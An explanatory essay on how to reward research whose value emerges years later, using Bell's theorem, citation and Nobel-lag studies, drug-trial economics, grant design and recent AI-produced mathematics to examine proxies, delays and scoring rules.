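# Rewarding research whose value appears only years later

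## Why is research hard to reward when its value appears late?

The value of a piece of research often takes years or decades to become clear. Universities, funding agencies and prize committees cannot wait that long to decide whom to hire and pay, and companies that train AI systems to do research want to score those systems' work within hours or days. Researchers' livelihoods therefore depend on early guesses about the value of their work, which gives them reason to choose work that looks good early. Economists, forecasters and computer scientists have proposed several remedies: markets in distant outcomes, payment after the fact, payment for forecasts, and early indicators such as citation counts. The history of one result in physics illustrates the difficulties that any of these remedies must address.

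### Bell's theorem, 1964 to 2022

In 1964 the physicist John Bell published a short proof about entanglement, the quantum effect by which measurements on two separated particles are correlated. Albert Einstein had thought that such particles might carry hidden properties that fix the results in advance. Bell showed that if they do, and if nothing done to one particle can affect the other at a distance, the correlations must stay below a limit. Quantum mechanics predicts correlations above that limit, so experiments could now settle a question that physicists had mostly treated as philosophy.

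Garisto (2025), in *Quantum Milestones, 1964*, counts fewer than a dozen citations of Bell's paper in its first six years. No one paid Bell to write it. His employer, the particle physics laboratory CERN, had hired him for other work, and he wrote the proof while on leave in the United States.

John Clauser came across the theorem in the library in the late 1960s, when he was a graduate student at Columbia University, and wanted to run the experiment. His teachers told him to stick to a mainstream topic if he wanted a job in physics, according to Physics Today's *Physics Nobel honors foundational quantum entanglement experiments* (2022). Freire (2006), in *Philosophy Enters the Optics Laboratory*, follows the later decisions through letters and grant files. Clauser went to Berkeley in 1969, where the physicist Eugene Commins called the proposed test worthless because thousands of experiments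 already supported quantum mechanics. It went ahead because Charles Townes, a co-inventor of the laser, arranged for money and a doctoral student, Stuart Freedman, to go to it. At about the same time, Edward Fry of Texas A&M University asked the National Science Foundation to fund a similar test. The reviewers raised no objection to the physics but advised the agency not to waste money on fruitless pursuits.

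In 1972 Freedman and Clauser published correlations that exceeded Bell's limit. Clauser then looked for a faculty post and did not get one. His former adviser wrote letters warning departments against hiring him for this kind of experiment, and one department chairman wrote to a French physicist to ask whether it was "real physics". Prejudice may not explain the whole outcome. Freire points out that American physics was short of jobs in those years, and that when an earlier writer, David Wick, asked several of the people involved whether the topic had hurt their careers, each said "no". Bell took the danger seriously. When the young French physicist Alain Aspect brought him a plan for a better experiment in the 1970s, Bell first asked whether he had a permanent position.

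Aspect published his results in 1981 and 1982. Bell's paper had 144 citations by the end of 1982 and more than 2,000 by 2005. Bell died in 1990. In the early 1990s, according to Physics Today, people began to see that entanglement could serve practical purposes such as encryption. In 2022, 58 years after the theorem and 50 years after the first test, Aspect, Clauser and Anton Zeilinger received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *How entanglement has become a powerful tool* (2022) justified the choice largely by what had grown out of the experiments: quantum computers, quantum networks and secure communication.

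The gatekeepers of 1970 were right on the question they thought they were answering. They expected quantum mechanics to pass the test, and it did. Clauser's own collaborator Abner Shimony put the odds at a million to one in its favour. Clauser hoped the theory would fail, and Richard Feynman told him to come back when he had found an error in its predictions, but none ever turned up. The experiment's value came from the skill that physicists gained in producing and controlling entangled particles. Nobody in 1970 had a use in mind for that skill, so even a perfect forecast of the result would have given little idea of the experiment's importance. Accounts of such cases are also biased, because historians find them by starting from a success and working backwards, while the reviewers had to judge Fry's proposal alongside unfashionable proposals that would have led nowhere.

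### What a reward depends on

Every scheme for rewarding research involves the work, a signal of its quality, a payer who acts on that signal, and a payment date. When Clauser was looking for a job in the early 1970s, the signal was senior physicists' opinion of his experiment, and the payers were physics departments. In 2022 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded him a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics for the same experiment, based on a signal that had taken half a century to build up.

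Resolution is the moment when the question behind a reward is settled well enough to pay the reward. The resolution delay is the time between doing the work, or making a forecast about it, and resolution. Its length depends heavily on which question the payer asks, and three questions that are often all called "value" resolve at very different speeds.

It takes different amounts of time to learn whether a result is correct, whether other people use it, and whether it mattered. A careful reader could check Bell's proof at once. AIP's *Entanglement and experiment, part 2* (2026) describes how Shimony received a smeared, badly typed draft, took it for the work of a crank, then reread it and changed his mind. The experiments took longer to settle. A Harvard team obtained the opposite result to Freedman and Clauser's, and the conflict lasted until 1976, when new tests by Clauser and by Fry both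 agreed with quantum mechanics. A handful of physicists were building on Bell's paper by 1969, but engineers of quantum devices began to do so only in the 1990s. Whether a result mattered takes longer still to judge and may never be fully settled, because a new application can raise the value of an old result and a better method can lower it.

Recent mathematics by AI has greatly widened the gap between confirming that a result is correct and learning how valuable it is. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the company's model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. Two weeks later the mathematicians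 interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) accepted the result but said that they had learned very little from its 166 dense pages. One of them thought that it could still help the field after serious rewriting.

A further complication is that a payer who promises money for a correct answer must state the exact question in advance. For the company's October proof about Yang-Mills theory, the mathematics behind particle physics, a committee of five physicists confirmed within about two weeks that the computer-checked code matched the problem the company said it had solved. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version, and that the physicist Edward Witten called the proof a very important milestone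 that would probably not change how physicists work. But Woit (2026), in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objects that the proof establishes existence only in a weak sense that the official statement of the prize problem rules out.

### What is lost while everyone waits

Researchers value a reward less when it is delayed. A prize that may arrive in fifty years does little for a physicist who needs a salary next autumn, and Bell died before he could share in this one.

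The delay also forces the payer to act on a proxy, an early measure used in place of the late outcome. The biochemist Katalin Karikó worked at the University of Pennsylvania long before her research on messenger RNA led to vaccines against Covid-19. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian, the university's student newspaper, her department head judged her by publications, citations and grant money and paid little attention to the research itself. Her former colleague David Langer explained that, to the department head, $35,000 spent on Karikó was $35,000 withheld from a new scientist who might make a discovery. The department head had to compare people whose results did not exist yet, and he had only proxies to go on. In 2005 Karikó and Drew Weissman made the discovery that later won them a Nobel Prize.

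Delay also makes it harder to work out which earlier decisions or contributors led to a result, a problem called credit assignment. After fifty years, this is hard even with good archives. The 2022 prize went to three people, but others also contributed, and there is no obvious rule for dividing a reward among them all. Bell supplied the theorem, Shimony and two colleagues helped Clauser turn it into a practical experiment, Townes found the money, and Freedman built the apparatus with Clauser. The tunable laser, developed for other reasons, let Fry collect in 80 minutes the kind of data that had taken Clauser about 200 hours. Even the mistaken Harvard result helped, because it prompted Clauser to repeat the test.

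### Paying for predictions

If the outcome is far off, a payer can try to buy a good prediction of it. One way is through a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay according to how a question resolves. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an independent team reproduces a certain finding by a set date, and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 30 cents, the price serves as a forecast of roughly a 30% chance. A trader who believes the true chance is 50% can buy at 30 cents, expecting 50 cents back on average, and the purchase pushes the price up. But the trader collects nothing from the contract until the question resolves or someone else buys it.

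A payer can also deal with forecasters one at a time, but some payment formulas reward exaggeration. The forecasting platform Metaculus gives the example of scoring people by the probability they assigned to whatever happened. Suppose a forecaster believes that a finding has a 70% chance of holding up. Reporting 70% earns an average score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while reporting 100% earns 0.70. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines a proper scoring rule as one under which forecasters do best on average by reporting their sincere beliefs.

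The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is a simple example. It is a penalty equal to the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For the same forecaster, the expected penalties are:

- reporting 70%: 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21
- reporting 90%: 0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

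Reporting 50% also gives a penalty of 0.25. If a sponsor pays $100 minus $100 times the penalty, a forecaster earns $79 on average by reporting honestly and $75 with either distortion. But the sponsor cannot calculate the payment until the outcome is known, because the formula depends on it. Scoring rules and markets give people a reason to predict carefully and honestly, but they do not shorten the wait.

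### Why AI research agents raise the stakes

An AI research agent is a system that carries out research tasks, such as writing proofs or running experiments, with little supervision. These agents can produce far more than people can judge. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the computing cost of finding all ten results at roughly $2,000. On October 6, 2026, the company released 722 manuscripts at once. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard went through thirty in his own specialty. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven that seemed relevant and one with a formally verified proof. He expected the community to need time to accept the results.

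Reviewers were short of time even before this. Landymore reports in *AI "Research" Papers Are Complete Slop, Experts Say* that submissions to NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, rose from under 10,000 in 2020 to more than 21,500 in 2025, and that the organisers now rely on doctoral students to help review them. AI may relieve some of the pressure it creates. Woit notes that other groups had AI agents writing explanations of the Yang-Mills code within hours of its release. But someone with enough expertise still has to read those explanations and judge whether the result is worth having.

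Old proxies for the value of research also become less reliable when output takes little effort to produce. Mathematicians have long earned credit by solving open problems, which worked tolerably well while a solution usually took a person months of thought and left that person understanding something new. Woit (2026) argues in *Slopocalypse* that OpenAI exploited this arrangement with its October release, collecting credit for solved problems without delivering the understanding. That is a hostile reading of the company's motives, and OpenAI says it wants to enable further progress in mathematics. Whatever its motives, solutions now take so much less effort to produce that a solution alone is much weaker evidence of understanding than it was.

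The other difficulty lies in how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a checking program or a judge gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers need the reward soon because each round of adjustment depends on the scores from the round before. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. His conditions include agreement on what a good answer looks like, a check that takes seconds, and the ability to check many answers at once. His counterexample is a new diet, which anyone can think up in a moment but which would take years to test.

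Correctness in mathematics and programming can meet Wei's conditions, but later use and importance rarely do. A proof checker in 1964 would have given Bell's theorem the same mark as any other valid proof. A developer who rewards only what a machine can check today will therefore get agents that are good at producing correct work, but will need another way to teach them to prefer important problems.

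## How many years pass before the value of research is known?

Bell's theorem was recognized with a Nobel Prize after 58 years, but one famous case doesn't show how long the delay usually is. To measure the usual delay, researchers need a large body of work and an event that counts as recognition. They have used citation surges, Nobel Prizes, commercial products and medical treatments, and their estimates range from a few years to a century.

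### Papers that gather citations late

A typical paper collects citations fastest within a few years of publication and is then cited less often. Some papers receive delayed recognition, with few citations for a long period and then a sharp rise. Specialists in citation data call these papers sleeping beauties. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) searched for them among 22.4 million papers from the natural and social sciences, dating back to 1900.

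They gave each paper a score called the beauty coefficient, B. On a graph of the paper's citations per year, draw a straight line from the count in the year of publication to the count in the peak year. For each year up to the peak, subtract the actual count from the height of the line, and divide the gap by the actual count or by 1, whichever is larger. B is the sum of the results:

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), summed from year 0 to the peak year

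Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t after publication and ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year.

An invented paper has no citations in years 0 to 9 and 20 in year 10. The line rises by 2 a year, so the gaps are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18. Each gap is divided by 1, and the total gives a score of 90. If the paper had received two citations in each of years 1 to 9, its score would drop to 36, because the gaps would be smaller and the formula would halve them. A paper whose citations climb steadily to their peak scores 0.

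Few real papers reach 90. A score of about 33 was enough for the top 1%, and about 318 for the top thousand. The highest score, 11,600, belongs to a paper by the chemist Herbert Freundlich on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces. Ke and colleagues date the paper to 1906 and its awakening to 2002, the year in which its citation curve lies farthest from the straight line. The fourteenth-highest score, 2,258, belongs to the 1935 paper in which Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics was incomplete. Bell took up that argument in 1964, but the paper did not awaken until 1994, despite Einstein's fame.

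These dates show when other authors began to cite a paper heavily, which may be long after they began to find it useful. Fisher's exact test and Kendall's rank correlation also score high, although both were standard statistical tools for decades. The number of papers that could cite earlier work has also grown.

Eleven years earlier, van Raan had concluded in *Sleeping Beauties in science* (2004) that such papers were rare. He counted a paper as deeply asleep if it averaged at most one citation a year for a set period of five to ten years, and as awake if it then received more than 20 in the next four. Of about a million papers from 1988, 48 slept deeply for ten years and then woke. Allowing up to two citations a year during the sleep added 311. Only one paper in his search went uncited for ten years and then received more than 60 citations in the next four. It was a 1986 paper by Larry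 Romans on supergravity, a theory that combines gravity with particle physics. In 1995 Joseph Polchinski rediscovered the effect it described, and a colleague happened to remember Romans's paper.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In van Raan's data, the number of sleeping beauties falls with roughly the 6.6th power of the citations required after awakening, so doubling that requirement cuts the count about a hundredfold. The choice of threshold therefore largely decides whether sleeping beauties look rare. Van Raan wrote that looser thresholds would yield between 100 and 1,000 papers a year. Ke and colleagues scored papers without using thresholds and found a continuous range of scores, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and the rest. But *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out that counting sleeping beauties with the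 beauty coefficient still requires a cut-off. Long delays are uncommon by either method, but how uncommon they are depends on the definition.

Some awakenings may be luck. Burrell (2005), in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?*, noted that if citations arrive at random, a paper can have a quiet spell and then a busy one without any change in how important people think it is. Ke and colleagues tested a version of this idea by randomly reshuffling citations among physics papers while keeping their order in time. The highest score in the reshuffled data was 30, whereas one real physics paper from 1951 scored 1,722. Chance might therefore explain mild cases, but hardly the extreme ones.

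Many of the extreme cases are better explained by another field finding a use for the work. About 80% of the top thousand papers got at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. In 1977 Wayne Zachary published a study in an anthropology journal of how a small social group split in two. It went almost unnoticed for about 30 years, until researchers who study networks adopted his data as a standard test for their methods. An anthropologist refereeing the paper in 1977 could have judged it accurately as anthropology and still missed most of its later value.

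### From discovery to Nobel Prize

The wait between a discovery and its Nobel Prize has grown much longer. *The Nobel Prize delay* (Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) compares the year of each award with the date of the discovery's most relevant publication, determined using the Nobel Foundation's website, biographies and Google Scholar.

| Field | Within 10 years, prizes before 1940 | Within 10 years, prizes after 1985 | Over 20 years, prizes before 1940 | Over 20 years, prizes after 1985 |
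|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 61% | 15% | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 48% | 18% | 15% | 52% |
| Physiology or medicine | 45% | 9% | 24% | 49% |

Part of the wait can be the time it takes to find out whether an idea is correct. Peter Higgs and François Englert published their theories in the 1960s, experimenters found the predicted particle in 2012, and the two won the Nobel Prize a year later. Discoveries may also wait because there are too few prizes. Yian Yin, a computational social scientist at Cornell University, told Scientific American that breakthroughs may be multiplying faster than prizes. Becattini and colleagues prefer the opposite explanation, that groundbreaking discoveries in fundamental science have become less frequent, so committees reach further back. They doubt that a committee would keep an exceptional recent discovery waiting while it honoured lesser old ones. Their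 argument depends on committees recognising exceptional discoveries early, which is doubtful for work like Bell's.

Whichever explanation is right, the Nobel lag is a poor guide to how long judging the value of research needs to take. It covers only winners in a few fields and leaves out people who, like Bell, died too soon to win.

### From discovery to practical use

In biomedicine, a paper that scientists take up late is hardly more likely than any other to be taken up late by inventors. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated two beauty coefficients for each of 852,919 papers, one from citations in other papers and one from citations in patents, and found a correlation of only 0.09 between them. But van Raan later found, according to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, that 16% of sleeping beauties in physics awoke when patents mentioned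 them.

Research can lead to commercial products fairly soon. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) lists a study by Edwin Mansfield that put the gap between academic research and commercialisation at about seven years for American manufactured products, including drugs, between 1975 and 1985. This gap can be measured only for research that led to a product.

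Medical research usually takes longer. Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research* quotes a 2008 study by Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, which examined treatments that at least one paper with 1,000 or more citations had declared effective between 1990 and 2004. The study traced each treatment back to the first paper or patent on how to prepare, isolate or synthesise it. The median gap between that first description and the earliest highly cited paper was 24 years, and the middle half of the gaps ranged from 14 to 44 years.

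There were only 32 such treatments. *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), a post on a research ethics blog, objects that the citation requirement favours treatments for common or prominent diseases. Neither bone marrow transplants nor any of the important antibody drugs for cancer qualified. A widely cited claim that a treatment works is also a poor point at which to stop measuring the lag, because the claim may be wrong. Where later studies contradicted the claim or found a smaller benefit, the median lag was 44 years, compared with 17 for the rest. Several of these treatments were old substances, such as vitamin E, for which studies in the 1990s suddenly reported implausibly large benefits.

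People who work on health policy more often quote a figure of 17 years from research to practice. Morris and colleagues reviewed 23 papers on the subject and found that three separate estimates of 17 years covered different stretches of the process:

- Balas and Bohen added up estimates for successive stages, from original research to use in practice. One stage alone could take anywhere from 6 to 13 years, and allowing for that turns their total into a range of 17 to 23.
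- Grant and colleagues traced advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of cited papers. The time ranged from 13 years for artificial surfactant, which helps premature lungs to work, to 21 for intravenous feeding. The other three advances took 17.
- Wratschko measured from the discovery of a drug to its sale, and 17 years was the top of a range that began at 10.

The agreement is therefore partly a coincidence. Only one of the 23 papers followed research all the way to its use in practice. Uncertainty about the lag matters for funding decisions. Morris and colleagues cite an estimate that British cardiovascular research returned 9% a year in health benefits if the lag was 17 years, 13% if it was 10 years, and 6% if it was 25 years.

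The choice of starting point can change the answer just as much. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, written early in the pandemic, considers how the wait for a vaccine might shrink from 17 years to 17 months. The first vaccines arrived within a year of the virus's appearance, but fifteen years after Karikó and Weissman's 2005 messenger RNA discovery.

### Faster checking of AI's mathematics

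As with the Navier-Stokes proof, AI can greatly shorten the wait to learn whether a mathematical result is correct. About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). People still had to find the mistakes in the others, though this too could be quick. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because a sign error had broken the argument in one and the other two relied on that argument. The company also revised 14 more, Infobae reported. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable and worried mainly about the proofs without a Lean version.

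None of this made importance much quicker to judge. The Harvard mathematician Michael Douglas called the release the start of a new era, but Melissa Lee of Monash University said a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. OpenAI presented the manuscripts as raw research data and promised to pay for workshops to help mathematicians interpret them.

### Value that falls after the reward

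A result can also lose value long after the researchers have received credit for it. For about 25 years, many theoretical computer scientists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the worst-case time needed to solve a problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether the variables in a certain kind of logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, hundreds of papers assumed the hypothesis to show that problems in areas such as databases and computational biology have no fast solution.

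On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. Its model had found a faster algorithm on October 16, and the company had a Lean proof the next day. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version establishes a slightly weaker time limit than the written paper, but one still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist and blogger, gives the running time as roughly exp(n/√log n) for n variables. With a million variables, √log n is only about 4, so the exponent shrinks to about a quarter of n, constants aside. The algorithm is still far too slow for the hardest large formulas, but it refutes the hypothesis, which ruled out any such improvement.

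The older papers are still correct. A typical one proves that if the hypothesis holds, some other problem cannot be solved quickly. But that proof no longer gives a reason to think the other problem is hard, though it may be. Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis, told The News International that the research built around it will not disappear, and the techniques in those papers may well find other uses. Still, a department that promoted someone ten years ago for showing that an important problem was hard relied on a conclusion that has now lost its support.

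Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) covered the refutation on their blog, *Computational Complexity*, within two days. Three weeks later, one of them wrote there that he hated having to judge theorists, but that departments need to decide on hiring, tenure and promotion.

### The work nobody rediscovered

Most of these figures come from studying work that somebody eventually valued. Ke and colleagues analysed only papers with at least one citation, which left out 12.8 million of the 35.2 million in their database. In such data, a valuable paper that nobody noticed looks the same as a worthless one. Recent papers are also a problem, because records that end in 2011 cannot show a fifty-year delay in recognition for a paper published in 2000.

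Van Raan thinks that most unnoticed papers stay unnoticed because they are not interesting. He looked into the matter because scientists whose work his institute evaluated sometimes explained their low citation counts by saying that they were ahead of their time. His counts suggest that later citations rarely support this claim, although they cannot show how many neglected papers deserved more attention.

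Following promising discoveries forward gives a fairer picture because it includes the failures, which a median of 24 years among successful treatments does not. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) tracked 101 articles from leading journals of 1979 to 1983 that announced a discovery with clear medical promise. By October 2002, 27 of these discoveries had reached a published randomised trial and 19 had a favourable one. Five were licensed for clinical use, and one was in extensive use. This count is also biased, since it covers only work that its authors and prominent journals already considered promising. If a funder in 1980 had promised to pay each team once its discovery was licensed, about 95% of the teams would have received nothing after two decades.

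Some of those teams might only have needed to wait longer, but their chances were poor, because discoveries that had not led to a published study in humans within 10 to 12 years seldom led to one afterwards. Van Raan similarly found that the longer a paper had gone with almost no citations, the less likely it was to become widely cited.

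## How much does a distant reward weaken the incentive to do the work?

A funder could promise to pay researchers a reward once the value of their work is known. If that takes twenty years, the promise gives them much less reason to do the work than the same sum paid today would. How much less depends on two rates. The discount rate is the percentage by which a payment's value to the researcher falls with each year of delay. The non-payment risk is the chance each year that the funder or the scheme disappears and the reward is never paid.

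For a reward V due after T years, with discount rate r and non-payment risk h:

present value = V × (1 − h)^T / (1 + r)^T

At a discount rate of 5%, $1 million due in 20 years is worth about $377,000 today. If there is also a 3% risk each year that the reward will never be paid, the chance of payment falls to 54% and the value to about $205,000. Over the 58 years between Bell's theorem and the Nobel Prize, the same two rates would reduce $1 million to about $10,000. Similar discounting applies to traders who tie up money in a long-dated contract.

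The formula leaves out the risk of failure, so a researcher also has to multiply by the chance of earning the reward. That chance can be small. Only 5 of the 101 promising medical discoveries from around 1980 had led to a licensed treatment two decades later.

### What investment can offset

The payer can make up part of the loss by investing the prize money at the start. In a fund that earns 5% a year, $1 million grows to about $2.65 million in 20 years. A researcher who discounts at 5% values that at $1 million today, so the delay doesn't reduce the prize's value to them.

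A researcher who discounts at 10% values the same fund at $394,000, or about $214,000 with the 3% risk of non-payment. Some people discount this steeply because they are more impatient than the market. Others need cash now, and a young scientist cannot easily borrow against a prize that may never come. An independent trustee can protect the fund if the payer goes bankrupt, but someone will still have to decide in twenty years whether the work deserves the money, and that person may interpret the promise differently. If the researcher dies first, heirs could collect the money, but it would come too late to support the researcher's own work.

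The formula does not account for career deadlines. A scientist whose contract ends in three years may have to leave research if a slow project has produced nothing by then. A larger prize in year 20 does not remove that risk.

### Cancer drugs and the length of trials

Researchers seldom get a dated promise of this kind, so economists have looked for settings in which similar projects take different lengths of time. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) uses cancer drug trials. A company usually has to show that a new cancer drug lengthens patients' lives, and this takes longest with patients who would live for many years anyway. Of two prostate cancer trials published in 2011, a company paid for one that enrolled men with advanced disease and took 3 years. The US National Cancer Institute paid for the other, which enrolled men with early disease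 and took 18 years.

Companies might avoid long trials because they are more impatient than society as a whole. Patents give them another reason. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies almost always file before trials in patients begin, so a long trial uses up the years in which they can sell without competition. Budish and colleagues compare those protected years with the drug's whole useful life, giving later years less weight. For a company no more impatient than society, the protected share is:

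share = 1 − d^(20 − t)

Here t is the number of years from patent to sale, and d is the weight of each year relative to the one before. If d is 0.95, the share is 58% for a drug that takes 3 years to reach the market and 10% for one that takes 18. Any extra impatience lowers both figures.

To see whether companies respond in this way, Budish and colleagues matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 groups of patients, mostly defined by the type of cancer and how far it had spread. There were nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread to distant organs, which had a five-year survival rate of about 10%, compared with just over 6,000 for cancers still confined to one place, which had a rate of about 70%. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across the groups, a 10-percentage-point increase in the survival rate was associated with 8.7%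 fewer trials.

That pattern might only mean that early cancers offer fewer scientific opportunities. Blood cancers help test this explanation, because the US drug regulator accepts blood cell counts and related measures as early evidence that a leukaemia or lymphoma drug works. Trials can therefore be short even when patients survive for a long time, and the number of blood cancer trials does not fall as survival rises. At a given survival rate, blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers, or roughly 60% to 80% more after adjusting for market size. Budish and colleagues estimate from this comparison that each year cut from the wait raises research investment by 7% to 23%.

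Even a perfectly patient funder would prefer quick projects to slow ones of equal value, so the authors also compared privately and publicly financed trials. A survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 9% fewer publicly financed trials and about 13% fewer privately financed ones. All six drugs and vaccines that the regulator had approved for preventing cancer had relied on either an early measure or publicly financed trials.

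Survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers between 1973 and 2003. Budish and colleagues calculate that if the other cancers had kept pace, their five-year survival rates would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, equivalent to about 1.07 more years of life per patient. For Americans diagnosed in 2003, that adds up to about 890,000 lost life-years, with a very wide 95% confidence interval of roughly 70,000 to 1.7 million. The estimate also covers every benefit shorter trials might have brought, including those that would exist even if companies were perfectly patient.

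The main doubt about a causal interpretation is that blood cancers differ from solid tumours in more than their trial rules. For example, their biology might be easier to study. Budish and colleagues reply that blood cancers with very poor survival, where an early measure saves little time, attract about as many trials as other cancers with poor survival. This makes a general scientific advantage unlikely, but there could still be an advantage that is greater for blood cancers with longer survival. Missing sponsor names for about half the trials in the registry also weaken the comparison of public and private trials.

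*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, a study of cancer trials in the least developed countries, reports contrary evidence. Companies there mainly sponsored trials in breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and three of those four have high survival rates even at a fairly advanced stage. But these cancers are common and have large markets, and Budish and colleagues adjusted for market size.

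Their results cannot separate the effect of impatience from that of patents. So in *What inventions are we missing?*, Williams (2019) treats the evidence as relevant to early measures and research subsidies, but not directly to patent reform. An early measure helps only if it is a valid surrogate, meaning that it captures the drug's whole effect on survival. Otherwise, companies may run more trials without helping patients live longer.

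### Why a good contract tolerates early failure

In the present-value formula, delay only lowers the value of a reward. Manso (2011) shows in *Motivating Innovation* that late payment can also have an advantage. In his model, a worker chooses in each of two periods whether to use a conventional method, try a new one, or do nothing. The employer sees successes and failures but not which method the worker chose. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but a success would show that it is better than the conventional one.

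In this invented example, the conventional method succeeds half the time. The new method is equally likely to work 80% of the time or never, so its chance of success on the first try is 40%. An explorer tries it once, keeps it if it works and otherwise returns to the conventional method. The table gives the average number of successes that earn the worker money.

| What the employer pays for | Conventional method throughout | Trying the new method first |
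|---|---|---|
| Every success | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Every success, with dismissal after an early failure | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Success in the second period only | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Exploring produces slightly more successes overall, but the threat of dismissal makes the conventional method the better choice for the worker. Paying the worker only for late success makes exploring the much better choice.

Manso's best contract for exploration follows this pattern. It pays well for a late success but nothing for an early one, because the conventional method is more likely to produce an early success. The reward for two successes in a row must be large enough to keep the worker from idling in the first period. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the contract may even pay a bonus for early failure, since failure is then better evidence that the worker tried something new.

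Neither the worker nor the employer in this model discounts later payments. Waiting helps because the second result reveals more about what the worker did in the first period. However, the worker must believe that the employer will keep the promise, and Manso proves that a series of short contracts cannot induce exploration as cheaply, and in some cases cannot induce it at all. A payer choosing a payment date therefore has to weigh the extra information against the shrinking value of the reward. The employer in the model can also recognise success by the end of the second period, whereas nobody could have recognised the success of Bell's theorem within the length of any normal contract.

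### Howard Hughes investigators

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and told him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third anyway. By his own account, his funding would have stopped without strong results before the grant ended. He got them within four years, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

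In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso retell this story and ask what happens when scientists do not have to take that gamble. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private non-profit, chooses scientists instead of projects. It typically appoints them for five years, lets them change direction, and keeps paying for two more years if it does not renew them. Its first review is lenient in practice as well as in policy, since publication records had no detectable effect on the first renewal but a clear effect on the second. By contrast, an NIH grant at the time typically ran for three to five years, paid for a specified project, and was hard to renew after a failure.

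The study compared 73 Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who still depended largely on NIH grants. The two groups were not equally accomplished at the start, so the study estimated each scientist's chance of a Hughes appointment from earlier highly cited papers, NIH funding, sex, degree, type of laboratory and similar facts. It dropped 49 scientists who had no good counterpart in the other group and gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled Hughes investigators. It then compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

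Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group. The increase was 55% for papers among the 5% most cited and 97% for those among the top 1%, although the standard error on the last figure implies a range of about 23% to 215%. They also published about a third more papers that did worse than any of their earlier work. The two groups' output diverged only four or five years after appointment, so an evaluation at three years would have found almost no difference.

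The extra failures are the best evidence that the appointments changed how the scientists worked. If the institute had merely picked people who were about to do well, their failures should not have become more common. But its judges might have been good at spotting people who were about to take risks. Hughes investigators also had generous budgets, and Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that the investigators did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. The programme combined money, time, freedom and expert feedback, and the study cannot show how much each contributed or whether the same terms would work for less exceptional scientists.

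### Longer grants and safer jobs

Of the 5,467 standard NIH research grants awarded in 2015, 80% ran for four or five years, according to *In Research, Time is as Important as Money*. Making grants even longer may do little for researchers without secure jobs. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked a representative sample of American academics how they would use hypothetical grants of random size and length. Longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Researchers also said they would focus less on speed if their grants were longer or larger. The survey did not observe how researchers use real grants, but its results fit Manso's argument that a late reward works best when people do not lose their jobs for failing early.

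Research on tenure offers weak evidence for the same conclusion. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) finds that academics publish more novel work and fewer highly cited papers after getting tenure. The trend shows no sharp break at tenure, so age or changing interests could explain it.

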